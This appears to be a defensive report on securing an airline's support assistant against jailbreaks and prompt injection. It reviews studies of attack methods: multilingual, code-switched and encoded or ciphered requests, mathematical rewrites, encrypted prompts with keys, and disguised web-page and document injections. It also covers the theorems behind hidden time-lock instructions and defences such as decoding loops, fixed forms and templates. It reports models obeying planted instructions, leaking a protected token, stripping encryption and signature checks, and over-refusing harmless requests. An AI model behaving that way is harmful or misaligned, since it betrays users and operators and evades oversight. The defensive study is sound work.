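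Marx and Dunaiski repeated this kind of test on seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, using Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful responses to more than 10% of single requests in any language, with 17% in isiZulu and 13% in Kiswahili. The comparison with 2023 isn't exact because they used only the 47 best-translated requests, but that can't easily explain such a large drop.

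Longer conversations worked much better. Marx and Dunaiski translated 55 conversations in which people had gradually led a model to a harmful answer. On average, these succeeded 73% of the time in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Kiswahili, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa. An English-only rule would not have blocked the English version, which was the most successful.

When native speakers improved the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, success rose by about 12 points in isiXhosa and isiZulu and 20 in Afrikaans. It also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but the speakers' ability to adapt to each answer probably accounts for much of the improvement.

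Neuwinger and colleagues tested newer open models on harmful requests in 60 languages. They also replaced the harmful details in each request with harmless ones to see how often the models refused the innocent version.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, original English | Harmful requests answered, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
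| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

Qwen shows that a model can be almost equally safe in every language without refusing many innocent requests. Testing Olmo only in English would have been badly misleading. Llama was more vulnerable in English, but the translated requests also contained new details, so language isn't the only difference between the two columns. The figures for harmless requests are probably too high, because expert reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked, compared with 91% agreement on the harmful ones.

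The researchers also rewrote requests around local organizations, events and groups. These versions usually succeeded less often than plain translations, but they revealed some failures that the translations had not.

### Mixed languages and transliteration

An attacker can translate only part of a request. Mixing languages is called code-switching, and many bilingual people do it. Ifebi and colleagues kept most of each request in English and translated only the words that made it harmful. An attacker can also use transliteration, which means spelling out the sounds of one language in another script, such as Korean in Latin letters.

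The researchers tested code-switching, transliteration and ordinary translation on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, using 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. Code-switching worked fairly consistently, with success rates for Zulu of 85% on Llama and 62% on Aya. The success of transliteration depended on the language's usual script. Its success rate was 99% for Korean and Hindi on Llama, but zero for French, which the researchers had rewritten partly in Cyrillic letters.

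These rates are hard to interpret because Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if a small model had misunderstood a request in Zulu and written something harmless. Marx and Dunaiski counted irrelevant answers separately and found more of them in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in the other languages. The three models are also small and old by current standards, so the results are more useful for choosing which kinds of text to test than for estimating how often a current assistant would fail.

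Both techniques cause problems for the airline's three tests. A message with five Zulu words among 40 English ones will probably count as English. The application could identify the language of each phrase, but then it would also flag a passenger who asks in English about a train from Kraków Główny. Transliterated Arabic uses only Latin letters, so it passes the character filter, and a language identifier trained on Arabic script may misclassify it as another language. Rejecting every message with a low confidence score would stop more of these attacks, but it would also block more short and misspelled messages from customers.

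### An English-only rule

The simplest language rule is to accept only English. This stops attackers from using the languages where a model like Olmo is weakest, and it lets the airline choose an input check that works well in English even if it works poorly in Yoruba. The airline can also test its assistant more thoroughly in one language than in 60.

How much safety this adds depends on the model. Blocking translated requests would remove a weakness in Olmo that the English tests didn't show. It would add almost nothing for Qwen, and with Llama, attackers could still use the language in which the model did worst. The airline should therefore measure the gap between languages in its own model before it excludes customers who write in other languages.

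The rule protects less against prompt injection, since someone who plants an instruction in a hotel's email can write it in English. If the airline also applies the rule to emails, it will reject genuine messages from partner hotels that write in Portuguese or Thai.

### Translating everything before checking

The airline could instead accept messages in any language and translate them into English before the input check. Ifebi and colleagues did the same with responses. Customers can then still write in their own language, while the check runs on English, the language it handles best.

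Such a check depends on hostile meaning surviving translation, which it mostly does. Marx and Dunaiski translated English prompts into each of their four languages and back, then compared the results with the originals using two measures. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meaning, while BLEU counts exact matches between sequences of words. The best possible score on both is 1.

| Language | Meaning preserved (BERTScore) | Wording preserved (BLEU) |
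|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Kiswahili | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| isiZulu | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| isiXhosa | 0.89 | 0.48 |

These are averages over two translations, so a single translation into English should usually do better. Losing the exact wording helps against GCG suffixes, which depend on particular tokens. But a check for fixed phrases may miss them in translated text, and a classifier trained in English may not recognize a name that marks a request as dangerous in one country.

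The airline also has to decide whether the assistant receives the customer's original message or the translation. If the assistant receives the original, anything the translator omitted or softened reaches it unchecked. A mistake in the translation, on the other hand, can change what the customer asked for.

Translating a prompt before passing it on also doesn't remove the attack, because a rewrite that preserves honest requests preserves dishonest ones too. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a defense called Semantic Smoothing on 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources. The defense rewrites a prompt several times, using methods such as translation, summary and paraphrase, then gets an answer to each version and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are safe. With the defense, the jailbreaks' success rate rose from 24% to 32% on Microsoft's Phi-4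 and from 56% to 62.5% on IBM's Granite 4.1.

Translation may make some models refuse less often. Ifebi and colleagues translated English requests into another language, back into English and then into the other language again. Compared with a single translation, this raised attack success from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya and from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama. They didn't test requests whose final text is in English, which is the case relevant to the airline.

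A translator that is itself a language model adds another risk, because it might follow an instruction in the untrusted text it reads. It might also refuse to translate a harmful message, as Neuwinger and colleagues found when they tried to produce their dataset. The application could treat a refusal as a warning sign, but the translator will also refuse some innocent messages, such as a passenger's report of a threat on board. Even so, for an airline whose customers speak many languages, checking a translation is better than banning those languages, provided that the assistant receives the same translation.

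### Plausible requests in a permitted language

The main objection to all these tests is that an attacker can write a fluent, believable request in English. It will have normal words, a normal number of characters per token and low perplexity.

Pratap and colleagues tested this with a perplexity filter. Their 100 jailbreaks used methods such as role-play, invented characters and hypothetical situations. They ran the prompts on six open models and scored each result at five perplexity limits, which gave 3,000 records. No prompt exceeded any of the limits, and 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks. The prompts were at least as predictable as ordinary ones, so no lower limit could have separated the two.

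The choice of model made more difference than the filter. Without any defense, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. But those models became vulnerable when the attacker split a request across four innocent-looking messages. The attack success rate rose from zero to 76% on DeepSeek-R1 and from zero to 5% on OLMo 3.1. Examining each message separately would reveal even less in this case.

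Wording matters as much for injections in documents. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, built an agent that summarized a web page while holding a secret token it was told to protect. The page contained an instruction to send the token to an outside address. GPT-4o never obeyed the instruction when it was overt, across ten kinds of attack with 20 trials each. When the page presented the token as a routine technical part of the request, GPT-4o sent it in 40% of trials overall, and in every trial with two of the wordings.

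Five paraphrases of one successful page worked between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have succeeded at least once about 96% of the time. But 13 pages that Rahman and Kim wrote around new pretexts failed in all 130 trials, so it is much easier to reuse a working page than to invent one. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the attacks failed in all 48 valid trials on the deployed ChatGPT product.

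*Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) found the same pattern with newer models. The agents had to edit a server's security settings. According to a compatibility note in one of the documents they read, an encryption method designed to resist future quantum computers was causing connection failures with older software, and the server should use a conventional method for now. GPT-5.1 removed the quantum-resistant method in 40 of 40 trials, compared with none of 40 when the document made no such recommendation. In 20 trials with an overt order to ignore its instructions, it never complied. In separate tests with no attacker, it removed the protection in only 5 of 180 trials.

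Claude Sonnet 5 resisted the note in all 30 trials. However, in all 20 trials of a second experiment, it complied with a request to remove a check on the digital signatures of software releases. A model's resistance to one plausible request is weak evidence that it will resist another.

Neither experiment used entirely ordinary prose. Rahman and Kim's pages contained web addresses and field names, and Han's note named an encryption algorithm, so a very strict perplexity filter might have flagged them. But it would also have flagged genuine technical documents, and an attack on an airline doesn't need such unusual text. For example, a hotel's email could describe a voucher as a normal step in handling a cancelled booking, in the same words an honest hotel would use.

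Detectors that check meaning gave conflicting results. Rahman and Kim used one to check each page for an injection, and it caught every disguised version without flagging any harmless page. But a published detector that Han tested gave the compatibility note an injection score of about zero. The attackers' different goals may explain this. A request to send a secret to an outside address is suspicious however politely it is worded, while advice to change a setting can be genuine. To judge the note, a detector would have to know whether the older software really was failing.

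Telling the model exactly what to protect also helped only with the harms named in the prompt. Han's prompt stopped the agent from removing the encryption method in all 40 trials, but the agent still made a different harmful change, which the prompt didn't mention, in 23 of 40. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, a fixed list of permitted destinations blocked every attempt to send the token elsewhere, regardless of the wording, but it would also block legitimate requests to unlisted addresses.

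## Encoded and encrypted text

A harmful request in fluent English passes the tests for ordinary prose, but the model may still recognize the harm and refuse. Some attackers instead encode the request, hoping that the model can decode it and the input check can't. The check then examines the encoded text, while the model works with the decoded text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) traces the risk to decoding that happens after the initial checks.

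Base64 is a simple example. It is a public rule for writing any data in 64 common characters, and email programs use it to send attachments. It takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time, divides them into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one character. "My bag is lost" becomes:

TXkgYmFnIGlzIGxvc3Q=

A filter that searches for "bag" won't find the word once it is encoded in Base64. Searching for the encoded word is also awkward, because the encoding depends on where the word starts in the text. On its own, "bag" becomes YmFn, but in "A bag is lost" its letters are split between two groups, QSBi and YWcg. Many current models can decode either version and reply as if the user had typed the text normally.

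Other disguises require more work from the model. A cipher has a rule and a key, which in a Caesar cipher is the number of places each letter is shifted. An attacker can also rewrite a request as a mathematics problem, which the model has to interpret. To read text encrypted with modern methods, the model needs the key and usually a program to apply it.

### Classifiers that pass encoded requests

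Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in plain text and in 19 disguised forms.

| Form of the request | Blocked by Llama Guard 3 | Blocked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 99 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Letters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
| ROT13 (each letter moved 13 places) | 2 | 0 |
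| Two other Caesar shifts, Atbash, Vigenère and Morse code | 0 | 0 |
| Base64, hexadecimal, binary and three similar encodings | 0 | 0 |

The plain-text row is calculated from other figures in the study. Neither classifier is very precise even on plain text, since Llama Guard also blocked 23 of 100 harmless requests on similar topics and WildGuard blocked 45.

An encoded request can get past a classifier that fails to decode it, or one that decodes it but still labels it safe. Developers can fix the second problem by training the classifier on more correctly labeled examples. If the classifier can't decode the text, something else has to decode it first.

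To separate the two, the researchers trained a simple probe to detect harmful content in a classifier's activations on plain requests, then applied it to the encoded ones. At first the probe seemed to detect harmful content in Llama Guard's activations for 77% of requests in one Caesar cipher, though Llama Guard blocked none of the requests. But Llama Guard's base model couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe was probably responding to surface features of the text. With stricter controls, the researchers could draw no conclusion about any cipher. When requests had zero-width characters between the letters, they did find harmful content in the activations for about 8 of 100 requests that Llama Guard passed and 7 of 100 that WildGuard passed.

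Llama Guard's underlying model couldn't decode 12 of the 19 forms, and WildGuard's couldn't decode 14. Failure to decode is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the zeros in the table, though the probe couldn't confirm it.

### Whether stronger models decode more or refuse more

An encoded request that passes the check still fails if the main model can't decode it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the open models tested could decode ROT13, and Llama-3.1-8B couldn't decode Base64 either. Two larger Qwen2.5 models could decode Base64, and about a fifth of their responses to harmful Base64 requests scored above the study's threshold for harm.

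More capable models can decode more kinds of encoded text. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested three Claude models on difficult science questions placed inside jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not, and decoding success correlated with performance on the questions (0.79).

Models also often refuse after decoding a request. *RoguePrompt* (2026) tested plain Base64 as a baseline for its own attack, with three attempts per request. The target models accepted and decoded about 93% of the requests but carried out only 17%. Most of the failures were refusals after decoding.

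*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) reports that even models with 8 billion parameters now seem to detect Base64 reliably. The evidence is weaker than that claim, because a small model that can't decode an instruction also fails to follow it. The undisguised instruction had the highest success rate in the study, at just over 12%, so encoding it made the attack less likely to succeed.

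Models refuse encoded harmful requests most reliably when the encoding is easy to decode. According to *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), newer frontier models can learn a cipher from the prompt alone, and each refuses harmful requests written in ciphers below a certain level of difficulty. Stronger models therefore decode more ciphers and refuse more harmful requests. But as models get better at decoding, they may become able to read new ciphers before safety training covers them.

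A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model understood what it refused. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They sent each request once in plain text and once with look-alike letters, inside a prompt that announced the encoding.

| Model | Refused, harmful plain | Refused, harmless plain | Refused, harmful encoded | Refused, harmless encoded |
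|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

All four models would look very safe in a test that sent only the harmful encoded requests. Llama scored well because it refused nearly every request. The result also depends on the encoding. With mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones, while Mistral refused every request because it couldn't read any of them.

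A model that refuses all encoded text may be acceptable for an airline, since customers seldom send any. But those refusals don't show that the model will recognize a harmful request in a form it can read more easily.

### Requests rewritten as mathematics

In formal logic, "one of my bags is lost" can become ∃x (Bag(x) ∧ Mine(x) ∧ Lost(x)), which means there is some x that is a bag, is mine and is lost. No standard decoder turns this back into the original sentence, because the writer chose the names Bag, Mine and Lost. If the writer had used P, Q and R instead, a reader would need definitions from elsewhere in the prompt.

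In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) had one model rewrite 159 harmful requests as problems in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. They sent the problems to eight other models, and the table shows the attack success rates for the six commercial ones.

| Model | Plain request | Set theory | Formal logic | Quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
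| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% | 60.4% | 58.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.9% | 24.5% | 31.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 27.7% | 32.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4% | 65.4% | 61.6% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 67.3% | 58.5% | 59.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 56.6% | 57.2% | 50.9% |

The researchers highlight that the two GPT-5 models are more robust. The improvement is real, but rewriting a request as logic still made it about 13 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did no better overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash. All six models now have successors.

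Mathematical notation alone did very little to make attacks succeed. The researchers also tried three mechanical rules that broke up the text or scattered symbols through it without changing the wording. On the four models tested with both kinds of attack, these rule-based versions succeeded 11% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the full rewrites and 8% for plain requests. The two kinds of attack used different instructions to the target model, so the rewriting may not explain the entire gap.

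A ban on mathematical symbols would therefore do little, since an attacker can write "there is an x such that" in words. The airline could use a classifier to reject anything that looks like a proof, because its customers have no reason to send one, but a mathematics tutor built on the same model would have to accept proofs.

### Encryption with the key supplied

An attacker can encrypt an instruction and include the key with it, because the encryption only has to hide the instruction until the check has finished. The check receives what look like random characters. A model that can run code can then decrypt them with a short program, and the readable instruction enters its context without having passed through the check.

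In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) and Townsend's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reported that encrypted instructions in web pages had got past safeguards in Grok and Gemini.

### Decoding until nothing changes

An application can reduce the gap between what the check examines and what the model works with by doing the decoding itself:

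1. Scan the text as it arrived.
2. Find any passages that look encoded and decode them with every method that fits.
3. Scan each decoded version, and keep the original.
4. Treat each decoded version as new input and return to step 2.
5. Stop when decoding produces nothing new. If the program reaches a limit on rounds or total size before then, reject the input.

One round of decoding isn't enough because encodings can be nested. In a web address, a space becomes %20. Encoding that again gives %2520, which one round only turns back into %20. The size limit matters because a small compressed file can expand to fill a computer's memory.

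Ordinary words can look encoded. The word "lost", for example, is valid Base64 and decodes to two unprintable bytes and a hyphen. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a system for finding personal data in web traffic. The system tries Base64 only on passages that match a strict pattern, accepts the result only if it is mostly printable text, and keeps both the original and the decoded text.

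ROT13 is harder to handle because any English text could be ROT13, and no pattern marks where to apply it. It is also its own inverse, so a program that kept applying it would switch between two versions forever. Step 5 therefore has to compare each result with all the earlier ones. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a rule engine that decodes ROT13 and six other encodings before comparing the text with 93 patterns.

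Each extra decoder also creates more chances for a false alarm. If seven decoders all applied in every round, three rounds would produce up to 399 decoded versions of one message. If each version independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about a third of harmless messages would trigger at least one. Strict patterns keep the actual number of versions far lower.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) list what their own scanner catches. The scanner checks product descriptions for hidden instructions before the descriptions reach an AI shopping agent.

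| Layer of disguise | Caught as it stands? | What the scanner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike Cyrillic and Greek letters | Yes | – |
| Zero-width characters | Yes | – |
| Full-width letters | Yes | – |
| HTML entities (web codes for characters) | Yes | – |
| HTML and XML comments | Yes | – |
| Markers for blocks of code | Yes | – |
| Prose in Spanish, French, German, Italian, Portuguese or Hebrew | Yes | – |
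| Identifiers split across several fields | Partly | A step that reassembles them |
| Base64 | No | A Base64 decoder |
| URL encoding, as in %20 | No | A URL decoder |

The two encodings that the scanner clearly missed are among the most common on the internet, and standard libraries can decode both. Louck and colleagues didn't test nested encodings, such as compressed data inside Base64, and say that catching them requires the kind of loop described above. The table also has no detection rates, so a "yes" doesn't mean the scanner catches every case.

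The scanner blocked none of 1,000 harmless shopping carts but 6 of 50 deliberately varied harmless texts (12%), including Hebrew policy text and numbered tutorials. Louck and colleagues treat the scanner as a secondary defense. Their main defense compares the contents and prices of the agent's shopping cart with what the shop displayed, which no encoding can affect.

The airline could skip the loop for customers' messages and reject any that decode as Base64, because customers have no reason to use Base64. Emails from hotels need the full loop, since ordinary attachments arrive in Base64 and ordinary links contain URL encoding.

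### Schemes that the loop does not know

When the loop stops, either the text is plain or the program has no decoder for it, and the loop alone can't distinguish the two. It has a fixed list of decoders, while an attacker can invent a new encoding for each message. Even ciphers that only replace each letter with another allow 26! alphabets, about 4 × 10²⁶. A program can often crack a long message by counting how often each letter appears, but a short instruction may not contain enough letters.

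The attacker can also explain a new scheme in the same message. To reverse it, the check would have to interpret and apply the explanation, which would make it another language model following an attacker's instructions. Small changes to a known scheme can also get past a check. In *Trojan-Speak* (2026), a set of classifiers caught every sample in standard Base64 or ROT13 but passed 96.8% of those in an unfamiliar variant. That variant also made the model much worse at answering questions.

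If the text that remains when the loop ends still fails the tests for ordinary prose, the airline can reject it. This stops most ciphertext without decoding it, but it doesn't stop a message hidden in the choice of ordinary words.

Removing the model's code tool deprives attackers of their strongest encryption schemes. Modern encryption requires many exact operations on bits, which a program completes instantly but a model working in text is likely to get wrong. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (May 2025), models failed to fully decrypt complex ciphers but understood parts of some messages. Newer models decode more. Removing the tool does not help against Base64, which many models decode unaided, or against mathematical reformulation, which requires no decryption.

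An airline's support assistant can do without a code tool. An application that needs one can scan the tool's output before returning it to the model, so the scan covers the decrypted text that the model will use. Scanning the output still can't catch anything that the model decodes internally.

### A theorem about transformed outputs

The argument from Rice's theorem concerns programs of unlimited size. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result for strings of limited length, which applies to checks on a model's output. Suppose a provider permits some outputs and forbids others according to their meaning. The theorem has three premises:

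- The model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, so that it returns the transformed text in place of its answer.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the check doesn't know which transformation that is.
- If a text is forbidden, its transformed version is also forbidden for anyone who can reverse the transformation. Glukhov and colleagues call this invariance.

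The provider must therefore either permit every output or forbid every output. Suppose it permits a string p and forbids a string y. Some reversible transformation turns y into p, such as one that swaps the two and leaves all other strings unchanged. The model could have produced p by applying this transformation to y, and the user might be able to reverse it. By invariance, p must also be forbidden, which contradicts the assumption.

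The invariance premise is reasonable if the user chooses the transformation without knowing the answer. Suppose a customer asks the assistant for another passenger's itinerary with every letter shifted three places in the alphabet. The customer can decode the reply to recover the itinerary, so a provider that forbids sharing the itinerary should forbid the reply too.

But in the proof, the transformation is chosen to fit both strings. Suppose the assistant replies with the word BAG. Moving its letters forward by 18, 0 and 17 places gives TAX, while moving them by 10, 14 and 0 places gives LOG. Every three-letter word has a key that produces it from BAG, so the information about which word is meant is all in the key and none of it is in the reply. Anyone who can construct the key that turns BAG into TAX already knows the word TAX, so forbidding the reply BAG would not keep that word from them.

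The all-or-nothing conclusion therefore depends on treating an output as harmful because of information the user may already have. Glukhov and colleagues partly recognize this, noting that an attacker usually can't know the output in advance and would need a transformation that works without that knowledge. In their example, the user and the model agree on a secret key by a standard method that is secure even if others see the exchange, and the model then encrypts its answer. The key contains nothing about the answer, and checking only the ciphertext can't reveal what it means.

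An output check can't evaluate the meaning of text it can't decrypt, but it can still reject all unreadable text. A provider could also permit only a short list of approved replies. Glukhov and colleagues argue that an encrypted answer would almost never match one of these by chance.

Even a short list of permitted replies leaks information if the user can ask repeatedly. With two permitted replies, an attacker could tell the model to use one for 0 and the other for 1, then request a secret one bit at a time. A 500-character text at eight bits per character would take 4,000 requests. Glukhov and colleagues point out that this only works if the user can describe the encoding in the input. They also say that their theorem doesn't establish a similar limit for checks on inputs. If the airline's customers can only choose a topic from a list, they can't ask for a coded reply.

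### The time-lock theorem and its premises

The theorem by Ball and colleagues, on checks much faster than the model, does apply to inputs. Its time-lock puzzles are based on repeated squaring. The puzzle's maker multiplies two secret primes to get n, picks a starting number r, and asks for the result of squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time.

For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, then n is 77. If r is 2 and t is 10, a solver has to start with 2 and square ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but the maker can use the primes to shorten the calculation. Because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) is 60, the maker can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for the solver to find this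 shortcut, and using more computers doesn't help because each squaring needs the previous result.

An attacker uses the answer to a puzzle to encrypt a harmful instruction. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits. The attacker then has a language model write an innocent prompt, using these bits in place of the model's random choices. For example, if "bag" and "suitcase" were equally likely, a 0 could select "bag" and a 1 "suitcase". The resulting prompt has almost the same statistics as any other innocent prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it.

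By the theorem, for any language model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a modified version of the model that behaves like the original on almost all innocent prompts but obeys instructions hidden in this way. No filter that runs much faster than the modified model can reliably distinguish the hostile prompts from innocent ones. "Much faster" means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than tᵉ, for some fixed e between 0 and 1, where t is the number of steps the puzzle takes. If e were ½ and the puzzle took a million steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to roughly a thousand steps.

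Three of these conditions limit what the theorem means for an application:

- **The model is specially built.** The theorem proves that such a model exists, so it doesn't rule out an effective filter for a particular commercial model.
- **The filter is much faster than the model.** A slower filter could solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that defeat slower filters, but in those the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use.
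- **The innocent prompts have high entropy.** Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a prompt is.

Attackers have since come closer to meeting the first two conditions in practice. According to *Unread or Unenforced?*, Fairoze and colleagues (2026) started from a similar theorem and built prompts that the target model can decode but a filter with limited computing power can't. The prompts got past four commercial systems and 14 open classifiers. The target models weren't specially built, so a fast filter can fail this way without the contrived model in the proof.

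Restricting input makes a difference through the entropy condition. The airline's four-field form has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible values, so a complete form can encode a number of at most 17 digits. The puzzle requires numbers hundreds of digits long, plus room for the encrypted instruction. If an attacker shrank the puzzle to fit, a computer could factor a 17-digit number in a fraction of a second, and a filter could then use the puzzle maker's shortcut.

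The theorem's conclusion is false when the set of possible inputs is very small. If the airline accepts only a choice from eight topics, it can test every topic before launch, as with the date field, and record which ones lead to acceptable behavior. The check then looks up the topic in a table of eight entries, which is far faster than running the model. Ball and colleagues allow this preparation, because their filter's designer can query the model in advance.

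The airline couldn't build such a table for the whole form, because trying every combination at a thousand tests a second would take about 1.9 million years. It would have to rely on the form being too small to hold a puzzle. That protection weakens if the assistant remembers earlier submissions, because an attacker could spread a puzzle over many forms in one conversation.

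## Replacing free text with fixed fields and templates

A form too small to hold a time-lock puzzle is also too small to hold most sentences, so the strictest restriction on users replaces written messages with fixed inputs. Customers choose from lists, enter dates and numbers within set limits, or fill the slots in a sentence the airline has already written.

### Rebuilding the airline's assistant

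Suppose the airline replaces its chat box with a form for delays, refunds and lost bags. A designer who simply turned the usual questions into fields might produce this:

| Field | What it accepts | Room for an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | One of eight choices | None |
| Travel date | A date in the past year | None |
| Number of bags | A whole number from 1 to 10 | None |
| Booking reference | Six letters or digits | One short word |
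| Surname | Up to 40 letters, spaces and hyphens | A short sentence |
| Email address | Any valid address | A short sentence, with dots between the words |
| Description of the bag | Up to 500 characters | A complete injection |

The airline can close these gaps without dropping any questions. It can look up the booking reference before building the prompt and reject any that doesn't exist. It can check the surname and email address against the booking, then keep both out of the prompt. Copying the surname from the booking record would be no safer than copying it from the form, because an attacker may have typed an instruction into the name field when buying the ticket. Instead of typing a description, the customer can choose from lists of six bag types, twelve colors and three sizes, which allow 216 descriptions. If a customer needs to mention a distinctive sticker, the form can include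 a comment box that only staff read.

These checks have to run on the airline's server. A drop-down menu in a browser limits only honest customers, since anyone can send the server a request with a paragraph in the topic field. The server must also leave the rejected text out of any error message it passes to the model.

### A schema around free text

Developers usually write the rules for such a form as a schema, often for data in JSON. But input can match its schema perfectly and still contain an injection. Both of these records could be valid:

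`{"topic": "lost_bag", "date": "2026-11-30", "bags": 1}`

`{"topic": "lost_bag", "details": "up to 500 characters of anything"}`

The second record is a labeled chat message, since its "details" field accepts anything that a 500-character chat box would. A schema keeps instructions out only if every field accepts a limited set of values whose meanings the developer defined in advance. A maximum length isn't enough, and neither is a pattern that accepts any letters and spaces.

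Free text can also get in through extra fields and word lists. JSON Schema, a common standard for defining the format of a record, allows extra fields unless the developer forbids them, and an attacker can choose both their names and their contents. A field that lets customers pick any number of words from a long list, in any order, would let them compose a sentence.

### Prompt templates

In the same 2023 paper as their theorem on transformed outputs, Glukhov and colleagues propose a way to fix the wording of whole requests in advance. A prompt template is a sequence T = (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), where each tᵢ is either an ordinary token from the vocabulary Σ or a variable from a separate vocabulary V. Each variable points to a value that the application stores outside the prompt. The model works with the variable's name and doesn't need the value.

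One example is an email assistant that users can ask to schedule a meeting with [Attendees] for [Date] at [Time], forward an email from [Sender] to [Recipient], or find emails about [Keyword/Topic]. The example includes ten such request templates and ten templates for summarizing incoming mail. A developer could find suitable templates by clustering past users' requests, and a classifier could match each new request to the closest template.

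Because the set of templates is finite and the model never processes the values users put in the slots, the developer can test every template. The developer examines what the model and any connected tools do, then rewrites or removes the templates that cause trouble. If the model always responds to the same template in the same way, 50 templates need only 50 tests.

The number of possible inputs grows quickly if the application relaxes these conditions. If it filled in a date and a flight number before the model read a template, that template would have about 3.6 million versions. Letting the model remember three requests would create 125,000 possible sequences of templates. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination of inputs and outputs could require unreasonable resources.

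Some of the slots in their examples also accept free text. A subject line is harmless to the model if an ordinary program only copies it. But if a model reads the subject line to draft the email, the template still passes free text to the model, as the JSON record with the "details" field does. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the application could instead send the values to conventional software, or to another model whose output it restricts.

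### What the language model still contributes

Glukhov and colleagues remark that if the model is deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), a lookup table could replace it. The developer would run each input template once, store the answers and switch the model off. An attacker couldn't inject instructions into the table, but Glukhov and colleagues add that it would be far less useful than a current language model.

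Stored answers would also be more consistent than a live model's. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's output can vary between runs even if the model always picks the most likely token. This happens because the server processes requests in batches, which changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding.

If the airline only needs to give general advice on eight topics, a table is probably the better product. A model could draft the eight answers in every language the airline supports, and staff could approve them before launch. A live model is more useful when the answer depends on records. A delay may involve a missed connection, a hotel stay and two sets of fare rules, in more combinations than staff could write answers for in advance. An ordinary program can calculate the refund, and the model can explain it using the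 airline's own data.

A live model can also match a customer's message, such as "my suitcase never turned up in Porto", to the lost-bag procedure. But this requires the model to read free text again, so the airline needs to restrict what that text can cause the model to do.

### Selecting from approved actions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe the action-selector pattern, in which the model reads the user's message and chooses one or more actions from a fixed list. An ordinary program performs them and shows the user the results, which never go back to the model. A shop's chatbot, for example, could fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the page for changing a password.

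An injection can still change which action the model selects. If the customer wrote it, the result is usually something they could have requested openly. The risk is greater when a customer pastes in text that someone else wrote, because an injection in that text might make the model select a cancellation the customer doesn't want. The airline should therefore ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that a badly built chatbot might act on another customer's order. They suggest asking for credentials or limiting each session to one customer's data.

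Actions with slots need the same care as forms. If the model fills in the amount of a voucher, a persuasive message can lead it to enter a higher one, so the program should calculate the amount from the booking.

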